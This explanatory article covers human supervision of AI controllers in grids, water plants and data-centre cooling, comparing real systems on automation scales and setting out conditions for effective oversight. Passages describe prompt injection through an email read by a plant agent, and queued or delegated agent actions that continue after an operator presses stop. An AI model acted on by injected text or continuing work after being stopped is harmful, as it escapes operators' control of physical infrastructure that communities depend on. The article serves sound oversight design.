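# Human operators as a check on AI that controls power, water and other environmental systems

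## Operators, controllers and the ways of sharing control

In human supervision of automated infrastructure, machines keep a power grid, waterworks, flood barrier or cooling plant within safe limits while a person on duty, the operator, watches and can step in. The controller is the device or program that reads the measurements and adjusts the equipment. For most of the past century, controllers followed rules written by engineers, and an operator could, with some effort, work out what a controller would do next. AI has begun to change this, because some controllers now learn their behaviour from data and some software can plan and carry out actions on its own. Whether an operator can act as a check on such a machine depends on how the two divide the work. The terms for describing that division come from control engineering and human factors research, and most are decades older than today's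 AI.

### The control loop

A small water plant, for example, draws water from a river and adds chlorine before sending it to a town. Bacteria survive if there is too little chlorine, while too much makes the water smell and forms harmful by-products. The plant therefore has a target, which engineers call a set point, such as 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre still present when the water leaves the plant. A sensor at the outlet measures the actual level. The controller compares this reading with the set point and changes the speed of the dosing pump, which is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The new dose changes the chlorine level in the water and therefore the next reading, which completes the control loop.

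The simplest controller needs one line of arithmetic:

pump rate = normal rate + K × (target − reading)

K sets how strongly the pump responds to a given error. The formula does not include conditions in the river. If a storm washes in organic matter that uses up chlorine, which engineers would call a disturbance, the reading drops and the pump speeds up. Feedback is convenient because it can correct for a disturbance without identifying the cause, but it depends on an accurate reading. If slime coats the sensor and it shows 0.6 when the true figure is 1.0, the pump adds chlorine to water that already has enough.

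Delay causes a different problem, overcorrection. Suppose water takes 30 minutes to travel from the pump to the sensor, and the controller raises the dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre every minute while the reading is low. A storm lowers the reading to 0.6. By the time the first corrected water reaches the sensor, the controller has raised the dose by about 3 milligrams per litre to make up a shortfall of 0.4. It then cuts back, equally late, and the dose swings up and down. Engineers can slow the controller down or measure a disturbance before it arrives, for instance by metering the flow and dosing in proportion to it.

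The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes three basic configurations in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. In a closed loop, the output feeds back into the input, as at the chlorine plant. In an open loop, preset settings control the output, as when a pump runs at a fixed rate regardless of the sensor reading. In manual mode, people control everything. Real plants switch among the three, and NIST recommends designing them so that when something goes wrong they can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, then to fully manual operation. The fallback is the simpler controller or manual procedure at the end of those steps.

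### What a control room adds

A water company needs a control room because it may have hundreds of control loops, spread over pumping stations, reservoirs and treatment works. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from remote sites and sends commands back, so an operator at a desk can see the chlorine level at a plant 40 kilometres away and switch its pump on or off. Alarms flag readings outside set limits, and operators follow written procedures for the foreseeable ones. Operators work in shifts and brief each other at handover. A shift supervisor sets priorities and makes decisions beyond an operator's authority.

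All this gives the operator a wide but indirect view. The incidents NIST lists for such systems include loss of view, loss of control, tampering with alarm thresholds, and false information on the operator's screen. The fouled chlorine sensor affects both the controller and the operator, since they usually rely on the same reading. Plants therefore often add operating limits, which are fixed bounds enforced by separate equipment. For example, a relay can cut power to the dosing pump above a certain rate, whatever the controller does or the screen shows.

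### Supervisory control

An operator in such a room rarely turns a valve. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) gave the standard description of this way of working, called supervisory control, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, which drew on a workshop of nine specialists. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators. A broader sense also covers a computer that condenses data for display, or turns a general command into detailed actions, without closing the loop. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates work out the details and report back in summary.

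They divided the operator's work into five tasks, which fit the chlorine plant easily enough:

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should control and when to shut it down. The operator reads the storm forecast and decides to hold a higher chlorine level overnight.
- **Instruct:** put the plan into the computer. The operator enters a target of 1.2.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments while it continues.
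- **Intervene:** break into the loop to stop a task, deal with an emergency or allow a repair. The operator switches the pump to manual because the sensor looks wrong.
- **Learn:** use the experience to plan better for the next storm.

The tasks run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a fast loop, intervening leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning more slowly still. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the resulting work as more intermittent than continuous, and as relying more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. They add that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. A good design therefore has to select information, draw attention to failures and show the likely results of each possible action.

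One argument for keeping human operators, made in 1984, was that people handled non-routine circumstances far better than any computer, partly because engineers could not put the plant's goals and behaviour into equations for such cases. Dividing jobs between people and machines is called function allocation. In the review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduce it to two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety for example, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both is seldom yes, so most tasks are shared between people and machines.

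The classic guide to dividing tasks between humans and machines is a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts. He assigned judgment, improvisation and inductive reasoning to humans, and fast response, repetition and doing many things at once to machines. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that such a clean split still holds, now that some software matches or exceeds people at tasks once thought uniquely human. Even where the split is sound, the tasks left to humans may not suit them well, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made famous in 1983.

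### From advice to action without a person

The best-known scale for how people and computers share control comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how a person on the surface might operate a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer's help. People have since applied its ten levels to aircraft, power stations and many other systems. The table lists the levels in the form that later authors generally use, applied to the moment after the storm when the chlorine reading starts to fall.

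| Level | What the computer does | At the chlorine plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator reads the sensor and sets the pump |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every available response, from a higher dose to closing the river intake |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two that would restore the target within an hour |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a higher dose, and the operator changes the pump |
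| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The operator presses "accept" and the program changes the pump |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The dose rises in ten minutes unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The dose rises and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The operator finds the change by opening the log |
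| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the program so determines | A message appears only for changes that the program classes as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator | The program doses the water and accepts no commands |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for supervision. Up to level 5 the operator is in the loop, meaning that no action happens without a person's approval. From level 6 the operator is on the loop, meaning that a person can stop the machine, but it will act without approval, even if the operator is on the telephone. The US nuclear regulator's guidance for control rooms has a five-step scale with a similar break in the middle, between "operation by consent" and "operation by exception". Which side of the break is safer depends on the situation. Waiting for approval is harmless if the chlorine level can stay where it is for an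 hour, but dangerous if untreated water is about to enter the mains. At levels 8 and 9, an operator may be able to override an automated action, meaning to stop, reverse or replace it, but have no occasion to do so because no message arrives.

Approval can also become meaningless when the operator has too little time to consider it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by engineers from grid, railway and air traffic organisations, uses the term "last time to decide" for the deadline for an effect minus the time the action needs to produce it. If storm water will reach the dosing point at 14:00 and a second pump takes 20 minutes to start, the last time to decide is 13:40. A request for approval that appears at 13:39 is formally level 5, but the operator has only a minute to agree before it is too late to start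 the pump in time.

The level of automation is set for each decision, so one plant can have several levels. At the chlorine plant, pump speed may change every second without approval, but an operator must approve any change to the target. Mussi and colleagues describe two arrangements for rescheduling trains that differ in the same way. In one, an AI system and a dispatcher explore and check each other's proposals for each disruption. In the other, the system detects problems, then decides on a response and carries it out. Human supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds, so they still control the policy but no longer control individual trains.

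The level of automation can also change with circumstances such as the operator's workload, an approach researchers call adaptive automation. Dickerson and colleagues report that the regulator's existing guidance is inadequate for such systems, particularly on what should trigger a change and how the operator's role shifts when it happens.

### Four stages of a task

A single scale of automation levels hides differences between the parts of a task, and Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues) uses a nearly identical sequence for nuclear control rooms: monitoring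 and detection, situation assessment, response planning, and response implementation.

At the chlorine plant, information gathering means measuring the chlorine level, either with a sensor or by taking a sample to the laboratory. Analysis means working out what the reading implies, such as that the level will fall below 0.5 within two hours. Decision is choosing a new dose, and action is changing the pump speed. One plant might fully automate the first two stages and leave the decision and action to the operator. At another, the operator might take samples and choose doses by hand, and the pump would then adjust its speed automatically. A single scale of automation would place both plants somewhere in the middle, even though their operators do very different jobs.

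An operator who approves every dose is in the loop at the decision stage. But if the readings, the forecast and the list of options all come from the same program, the operator has nothing independent to check them against. Laws that require human oversight of AI place duties on that operator, but the design of the first two stages largely determines what the operator can see.

### When nobody wrote the rules

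Everything so far applies to any controller, but how the controller works inside also matters. The main reference on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or move physical equipment.

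Traditional industrial automation is rule-based. Much of it is written in ladder logic, a notation that grew out of relay wiring and expresses if-then rules. A rule at the chlorine plant might sound an alarm and start the standby pump if the level stays below 0.5 for ten minutes. An engineer can find the rule, read it and predict what it will do, even if it is a bad rule.

A learned controller's behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Engineers might train a program on three years of records of flow, temperature, cloudiness, dose and resulting chlorine level to find the dose that best holds the target. The program can use relationships too complex for anyone to write down, and it may well dose better than the formula with K in it. But its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "after a storm, add more". CISA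 says that, as a result, errors are harder to diagnose and correct, audits are harder to carry out, and recovery from a fault can take longer.

CISA also warns of drift, a loss of accuracy when a model's input data differs from its training data. If the chlorine plant switches from river water to a reservoir, the old records no longer describe the incoming water. A fixed formula can also go wrong after such a switch, but with a formula, an engineer can see which assumption has failed.

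Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take text as input. Engineers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent is software that can start actions on its own, and many agents are built around a language model. At the chlorine plant, an agent might read the weather forecast, the maintenance log and an email from the laboratory, select a higher dose, and send the command through SCADA. Unlike an ordinary controller, which has a fixed set of inputs and one thing it can change, the agent has open-ended inputs. A sentence in the email could therefore change its actions, either accidentally or because an attacker intended it to. Such an attack is called prompt injection, and CISA counts it among the risks specific to AI.

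CISA describes a plant as a set of layers, with sensors and pumps at the bottom and business systems at the top. Predictive models typically work in the lower, operational layers, and language models work in the office layers, often on data copied out of the plant. An agent that can only read this copied data can reach level 4 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale at most, because someone else has to operate the pump. If the plant lets the agent write to SCADA directly, it can act at level 7 or above, even if it has been instructed to wait for approval. To hold it at level 5, the control system must reject any command that an operator hasn't confirmed.

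## AI in power, water and cooling control today

In late 2026, few of the AI systems in power and water control rooms can write to SCADA. Most forecast, sort or recommend, and an operator who agrees acts through the ordinary control system. In a few places AI controls equipment directly, always for a narrow task such as calling up reserve power or cooling a data centre. Most public descriptions come from the organisations that built or bought the systems, so they are better evidence of what a system is allowed to do than of how well it works.

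### Forecasts in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the grid that carries about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives a short list of tools in use. One predicts how much energy each of the grid's batteries will hold, and their total. Another predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour. The forecast averages the results of seven models, and a neural network adds another for some extreme weather.

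These tools read operating data and change nothing on the grid, so an operator can disregard a forecast without having to stop anything. A wrong forecast can still do harm if the operator believes it. If the forecast is that the batteries will be 60 percent full at seven in the evening and they are only 20 percent full, the operator may not have called up a gas plant that needs an hour to start.

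ERCOT also lists among its current uses a tool that looks for abnormal prices in the electricity market, although it was still developing the tool. Most of those abnormal prices came from wrong data fed into the program that sets how much each generator should produce. The existing automated check follows fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months even though staff were assigned to validate the results.

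ERCOT names 14 further applications as possibilities, from predicting equipment failures to tracing the source of oscillations. It suggests that language models might one day recommend emergency steps such as load shedding, or cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. It also lists obstacles: much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach, few of its staff have experience with machine learning, and security standards for the North American grid restrict the use of cloud computing.

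### Switching plans in the Netherlands

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has GridOptions, one of the few AI tools that is both in a control room and described in technical detail. It deals with congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can pay a power station to produce less, which is expensive, or reroute the power by changing connections inside substations. Lines meet in a substation at heavy conductors called busbars. Opening the switch that couples two busbars splits the substation electrically, so power takes different routes through the surrounding grid.

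Rerouting costs little, but there are many ways to do it. Suppose an area has nine substations, each with one normal configuration and nine others in which its coupler is open. That gives a billion combinations. Even if no more than three couplers may be open at once, about 64,000 remain, and the best one in the morning may be a poor one at noon, when solar parks reach full output.

The first version of GridOptions covers an area with nine controllable substations and works on the evening before the day in question. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the full search roughly as follows:

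1. The program reads TenneT's model of the grid and its forecasts of production and consumption for the next day.
2. For every permitted configuration and every time step, it estimates the flow on each line with simplified equations. It does this for the intact grid and again for the loss of any single component, a test that engineers call N-1.
3. It discards configurations that would overload something and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
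4. It strings configurations together into plans for the whole day and looks for the cheapest plan under many different definitions of "cheap".
5. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 varied ones, and recalculates them with the full simulator that TenneT uses in its daily operations.
6. A dashboard shows the operator how each plan performs, hour by hour.

The fourth step is where the trade-offs come in. In simplified form, each step of a plan has a cost:

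cost = w₁ × line loading + w₂ × switching actions + w₃ × open couplers

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each objective counts. If all the weight is on switching actions, the best plan is to switch nothing, even if some lines run close to their limits. The plan may call for switching several times a day if all the weight is on loading. The program draws many sets of weights at random, so the operator gets a range of compromises and does not have to accept the one the programmers think is right.

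None of these steps uses a model trained on data, although the tool's makers and others call it AI. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a later way to speed up the calculation. An engineer can therefore check why a plan scored well. The operator's difficulty is that there are too many plans, and unfamiliar ones take time to understand.

TenneT changed the tool for this reason. Generating new plans every evening would have meant long computing times and a lot of new material for the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it on a real grid. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist, and each evening the program only recalculates how the listed plans would perform the next day. The broad search runs separately on past days, and the developers revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. The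 fixed list probably leaves out some good plans, but operators have time to study it, so their approval is better informed. According to Viebahn and colleagues, simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

GridOptions cannot switch anything itself. An operator decides whether to use one of its plans and, if so, carries it out. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this "AI-assisted full human control" and describe two arrangements that give the AI more autonomy. In joint decision-making, the person and the program can both observe, decide and act, and each needs information about what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, the operator directs self-contained automatic functions and steps in when one fails. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to be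 shown to be reliable before TenneT tries either arrangement, and note that it does not yet show operators how uncertain its results are.

For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. GridOptions, still at an early stage, was one of the tools on their desks, and they consulted it to compare its suggestions with their own judgment. In one incident, an operator saw the load on a line reach 110 percent of its limit, opened the forecast and found no sign of a problem. At 120 percent he tried two ways of rerouting the power in a simulation, and neither was good enough. GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software, so nothing in its data would have prompted a plan for that overload.

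Jan Viebahn of TenneT helped write both papers and supervised Koster's work at the company, so these three accounts are not independent. However, a wider survey by NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, is consistent with them. NESO found such switching tools partly developed and operational at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators, so the program's results pass through two groups of people before any switching. NESO estimates that full automation would cost £50 million to £100 million over several years.

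### Outage reviews and automatic reserves

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has given AI agents a larger share of the preparatory work. CAISO runs California's grid and also oversees reliability across much of the western United States. That oversight includes reviewing planned outages, when owners take a generator or line out of service for maintenance. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. A reviewer has to check, for example, that two lines into the same city will not be out at once.

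*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives the fullest description of the system. It reports on a 2026 panel of engineers, including one from CAISO. Its author, Khuhro, works for the system's supplier, OATI, which built the agents with CAISO. One agent checks the next day's outages at night and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the passages it relies on. A third monitors critical outages as conditions change and raises alerts. The agents read outage requests, procedures and past records, and some start work without being prompted. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and have final authority.

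Khuhro says the system is in production and processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes a night, whereas a similar review used to take analysts around 40 hours in total for each day of outages. Khuhro gives no figure for how many dangerous combinations the agents miss, which is the number that matters for safety. When someone at the panel asked about missed events, the answer was to compare the results with older methods and to keep people in the process as a second check. That check is weaker if reviewers look only at the requests the agents have flagged. Stopping the agents is easy enough in principle, but analysts would then have to do around 40 hours of manual work for each day of outages, and CAISO would need to have kept enough of them to do it.

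Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets an AI tool decide when to use control energy, the power that suppliers hold in reserve for when production and consumption don't match. The tool predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them fully automatically, while operators keep an overview. This is level 7 or above on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, because the reserve starts without anyone's consent. The tool's range of actions is small, though. It chooses among offers that suppliers have already made, and it does not open lines or reconfigure substations. An operator can notice that it has activated too much power, but some of that power will already be flowing by then.

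### Assistants still in the laboratory

The most ambitious designs for control rooms come from two US national laboratories. Both designs use language models, and neither has the authority to operate a grid.

eGridGPT began at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. One of its intended jobs is sorting alarms. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, estimate that Texas operators faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, against about 1,000 on an average day. Many of those alarms would have been consequences of the same few faults. If one line fails, neighbouring lines overload, voltages drop and dozens of devices report it separately. An assistant that traces the alarms back to the failed line could save the operator crucial minutes. If it traced them to the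 wrong line, it would cost minutes instead.

eGridGPT would also run studies on request. An operator might ask whether the grid would stay stable after losing a certain power station. The program would collect the necessary files, write a short piece of code to start the simulation and read the result. If the simulation showed outages spreading, it would write more code to test a remedy, such as raising output elsewhere. Before the operator saw a recommendation, a digital twin, meaning a simulated copy of the grid fed with real measurements, would check it. The operator would then review the recommendation and decide.

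The digital twin is a safeguard against a language model that invents an answer, because the simulation will show an overload regardless of what the model wrote. It is less effective against errors in its own data about the grid. A dangerous plan can pass the test if the twin's records show a line in service that a repair crew has disconnected. Choi and colleagues stress that engineers must validate grid models and clean up the data before AI can rely on them.

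The alarm assistant, SEA-IT, has moved beyond the design stage. In the presentation *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) shows its dashboard and says that its AI model runs on local computers, which would be necessary at utilities that keep control data out of the cloud. Choi names no control room that uses it, but lists reasons why utilities hesitate: confidentiality agreements block access to the data needed for training, rare emergencies may be unlike anything the AI has encountered, and human operators must be certified, while no equivalent certification exists for AI.

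Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago have built GridMind, a system that divides work among several agents. One schedules power production. Another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane, then looks for equipment that might fail and how outages could spread. Language models coordinate the agents and explain the results in plain language. According to Argonne's *GridMind*, all the numbers come from established engineering software, and the system verifies them before the user sees them.

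This arrangement keeps the language model from doing the arithmetic, where an invented figure could be hard to spot. The model still interprets the question, however. If an operator asks whether the grid can survive "the storm", the system might correctly calculate the effects of the wrong storm, and checking the numbers would not reveal the mistake. In tests on standard grid models with several language models, GridMind consistently produced correct results. Standard grid models are a sensible first test, but they lack the stale readings, half-finished repairs and interruptions of a working control room.

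### Water treatment and reservoirs

Many employees at a water utility can use AI even when its control room uses very little. In the American Water Works Association's *DC Water adds agents to its roster* (2026), DC Water, which serves Washington, reports that nearly 70 percent of its employees use AI tools. The uses the article describes are administrative, such as finding forms and tracking whom the human resources team has contacted. Errors in these tasks do little harm, and staff can correct them the next day.

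K-water, South Korea's state water company, has gone much further at its treatment plant in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. AI there sets chemical doses, including the dose of coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together and sink. The right dose depends on the incoming water, and operators traditionally find it through laboratory tests and experience. K-water calls this autonomous operation, with staff in a supervisory role. The World Economic Forum has added Hwaseong to its list of model industrial sites, an award given mainly for productivity. A record of how often and how quickly staff reversed a dose would be better evidence of effective supervision.

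Coagulation suits automatic control in some ways. Instruments can measure the cloudiness of the water before and after treatment, a mistake usually shows within hours, and later stages such as filtration partly correct it. Operating limits can also keep the dose within a set range.

At reservoirs, AI is typically used one step earlier, to make the forecast. Weather models trained on past data predict rainfall, and other models use that prediction to estimate the inflow. Suppose a reservoir has room for 10 million cubic metres and the forecast says that 14 million will arrive within two days. The operator has to release 4 million beforehand, or about 46 cubic metres a second for 24 hours. Waiting for certainty could flood the river below the dam, but if the operator releases the water and the storm misses the valley, the town has lost water that it may need in August. The operator could check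 the forecast against a second one if it were available, along with a stated margin of error.

### When a stop command misses the queue

An operator can easily stop a conventional controller, for example by switching a chlorine pump to manual so that the controller's signal no longer reaches it. An AI agent may have started several actions before anyone decides to stop it, and some of them can continue after the agent is stopped.

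Suppose an agent at the chlorine plant has permission to prepare for a storm. At 14:00 it schedules a higher dose for 14:30, asks a second agent to fill the town reservoir and drafts an order to go to the chemical supplier at 15:00. At 14:10 the operator learns that the storm has changed course and presses "stop". The agent's window closes and its status light goes out. At 14:30 the dose rises anyway, because the command was already waiting in the plant's scheduling software. The second agent keeps filling the reservoir because nobody told it to stop, and the supplier receives the order at 15:00.

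Tsipursky describes this problem for companies that run internet networks in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (2026), and applies the same argument to water utilities in *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, published in Water Online. Both are opinion pieces. The broadband article argues that companies should test for the fault before an accident happens, and is not based on one that already has.

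The first step in fixing this is to give an agent a credential, a kind of digital key, that expires at a set time, and to put the same limits on any task it passes on. This only helps if the equipment checks the key at the right moment. Suppose a command to raise a dose at 14:30 enters the queue at 14:00, and an operator cancels the key at 14:10. The dose will still rise if the scheduling software checks the key only when the command enters the queue. A second check just before the software carries out the command would stop it.

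Tsipursky proposes a drill to find out which of these a company has. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes, including a message waiting to be sent and a queued update. Halfway through, someone withdraws the agent's permission. A separate check, which does not accept the agent's own dashboard as proof, then establishes whether the queued actions stopped, whether the key still works, whether delegated tasks ended and whether the logs recorded it all.

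In a physical plant, stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish, a problem that office networks mostly don't have. If the agent has closed one valve and was about to open another, an immediate stop may leave a pump pushing against a closed pipe. A stop command therefore has to cancel the agent's pending actions and hand control to a fallback that can bring the equipment to a safe state from wherever the agent left it.

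### Google's cooling controller

The best-known example of a learned controller with a planned exit is several years old. Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and chillers, pumps and cooling towers have to remove it. In 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind introduced an AI system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 the companies removed the approval step and let the AI change the settings itself. DeepMind described the new arrangement that August in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*:

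1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
3. The program ruled out combinations that would break the safety limits set by the operators, along with any whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It then chose the one with the lowest expected energy use.
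4. It sent this choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before acting on it.
5. If the AI broke a safety limit, it lost control automatically. Operators could also leave AI mode whenever they wanted, and conventional rules then took over.

The fourth step matters most for safety. To check the AI's instruction, the local system needed only the lowest water temperature the equipment could handle, not the AI's reason for requesting colder water. A fault in the cloud could not change that limit. Such a check catches a bad instruction but, as at the chlorine plant, offers less protection against a faulty sensor.

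The design also avoids most of the queue problem, because the controller chose new settings every five minutes and kept no long list of pending tasks. When an operator switched it off, little remained to cancel, and control passed to the rules that had run such plants for years.

Google reported that energy savings from its AI cooling control grew from 12 percent at the start to about 30 percent after nine months. It had confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Mistakes in cooling are also easier to correct, because the temperature in a large plant usually changes over minutes, sensors measure it well, and an operator has time to take over. On a power grid, a failed line can overload neighbouring lines before an operator can respond.

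Other cooling projects took the same approach, with smaller savings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a controller that learns from the results of its actions. It saved about 9 and 13 percent of the energy in tests at two commercial sites. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator had cut the energy use of its data centres' supply fans by 20 percent on average in a pilot. These results measure efficiency, not how well operators would notice and correct a controller that had gone wrong.

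### How much each system may do alone

The table lists systems from the least to the most freedom to act, with their approximate levels on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. It leaves out conventional automation such as the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, where a computer can close the barrier without approval but follows written rules.

| System | What it may do without approval | What people do | Level | Status |
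|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's forecasts | Predict battery charge and large loads | Make every operating decision | 1 | In use |
| GridOptions | Calculate how a shortlist of switching plans would perform | Choose a plan and do the switching | 3 | In use for a small area |
| GridMind | Run studies and recommend a response | Ask the questions and decide | 4 | Prototype |
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Sort alarms, run studies and recommend a response | Review the advice and act | 4 | Prototype |
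| CAISO's outage agents | Start reviews, flag problems and send alerts | Decide on each outage | 4 | In use, according to the supplier |
| K-water's Hwaseong plant | Set chemical doses | Supervise | 7 or above | In use, and "autonomous" in K-water's own description |
| Swissgrid's reserve tool | Select and activate reserve power | Keep an overview | 7 or above | In use |
| Google's cooling controller | Change cooling settings every five minutes, within two sets of limits | Set the limits, monitor and leave AI mode if necessary | 7 or above | In use from 2018 |

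## What makes human oversight an effective check

An operator is an effective check on an AI controller if having the operator there makes accidents rarer or less severe. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to AI in general, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Staffing, formal approval and legal responsibility are not enough to make human oversight an effective check. A company can have an operator on every shift, but the screen may show nothing that would reveal the controller's mistakes. Formal approval requires only a click, so if an operator accepts all 200 doses that a program proposes in a week, the log will show 200 approvals even if five of the doses were wrong. Legal responsibility for accidents may make operators more careful, but it can't give them a reading they don't have. Gaube and colleagues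 warn of an "illusion of human control" when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To do that, they say, a person must know enough about the situation ("epistemic access"), be able to change the system or its effects ("causal power"), be in charge of their own conduct ("self-control") and want to reduce the risk ("fitting intentions").

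The conditions are easiest to tell apart when an operator lacks only one of them. Suppose the learned controller at the chlorine plant starts adding far too little chlorine at two in the morning.

Sterz and colleagues require the operator to know enough to recognise the danger and choose an action that reduces it, but not to have perfect knowledge. An operator can be awake, willing and equipped with a working manual switch, yet still lack this knowledge. If the outlet sensor is stuck at 1.0 and the screen shows nothing else, the operator has no reason to use the switch. A second, independent sensor might be enough, even if the operator does not understand how the controller works internally.

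Now suppose that a hand sample shows 0.3 and the operator switches the pump to manual, but five minutes later the scheduling software restores the controller's setting. This operator lacks power, because the switch is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Objecting is also a pseudo-option in a workplace that ignores operators' objections by default. An unattractive option still counts as a real one, so an operator who could also close the river intake would have power, even if closing it were expensive.

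An operator in the sixteenth hour of a double shift may have a correct reading and a working switch but be unable to concentrate on either. The same problem arises, according to Sterz and colleagues, when a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion soon reduces the operator's knowledge too, so lack of concentration and lack of knowledge overlap in practice. They still need different remedies, because a better display does not help someone who is asleep.

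The last operator sees the problem, could fix it and is wide awake, but leaves it for the day shift. Every override requires a written report, and the plant manager has complained about chemical costs. According to Sterz and colleagues, having to explain their decisions can make people more attentive, but it can also deter them from overriding a system if they expect the override to be hard to justify. A plant could reduce that effect by also asking operators to explain why they accepted the system's doses, for example by reviewing a few accepted doses each week.

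Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so they summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". By this definition, the operator with the useless switch is not morally responsible for the bad water, regardless of the employment contract. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying the definition in law, where responsibility has many meanings. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

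The four conditions work well for finding what is missing in a control room but are less useful for deciding how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, since a factory robot and a university admissions program need different things.

### Enough time

An operator can meet all four conditions and still be too late. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of several things that weaken a person's knowledge and power, but in a physical plant it can be a condition of its own, with figures attached:

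time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time until harm and the time operators need to prevent it are both measured from the moment the controller goes wrong. In an illustrative example, a learned controller cuts the chlorine dose far too low at 14:00. The under-chlorinated water takes 30 minutes to reach the outlet sensor and another 60 to reach the first houses, so the harm would begin at 15:30. An alarm sounds at 14:40, after the sensor has read below 0.5 for ten minutes. The operator takes a sample by hand to rule out a sensor fault (20 minutes), talks to the shift supervisor (10 minutes) and closes a valve at the edge of town (10 minutes), leaving the town to draw temporarily on its reservoir. The valve is shut at 15:20, ten minutes before the under-chlorinated water would have reached the houses.

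On a hot day the town uses twice as much water, which therefore moves through the plant and the main twice as fast.

| Minutes | Ordinary day | Hot day | Hot day, with an alarm on the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 40 | 25 | 1 |
| Diagnose | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Decide | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 65 | 41 |
| Time until harm | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Margin | 10 | −20 | 4 |

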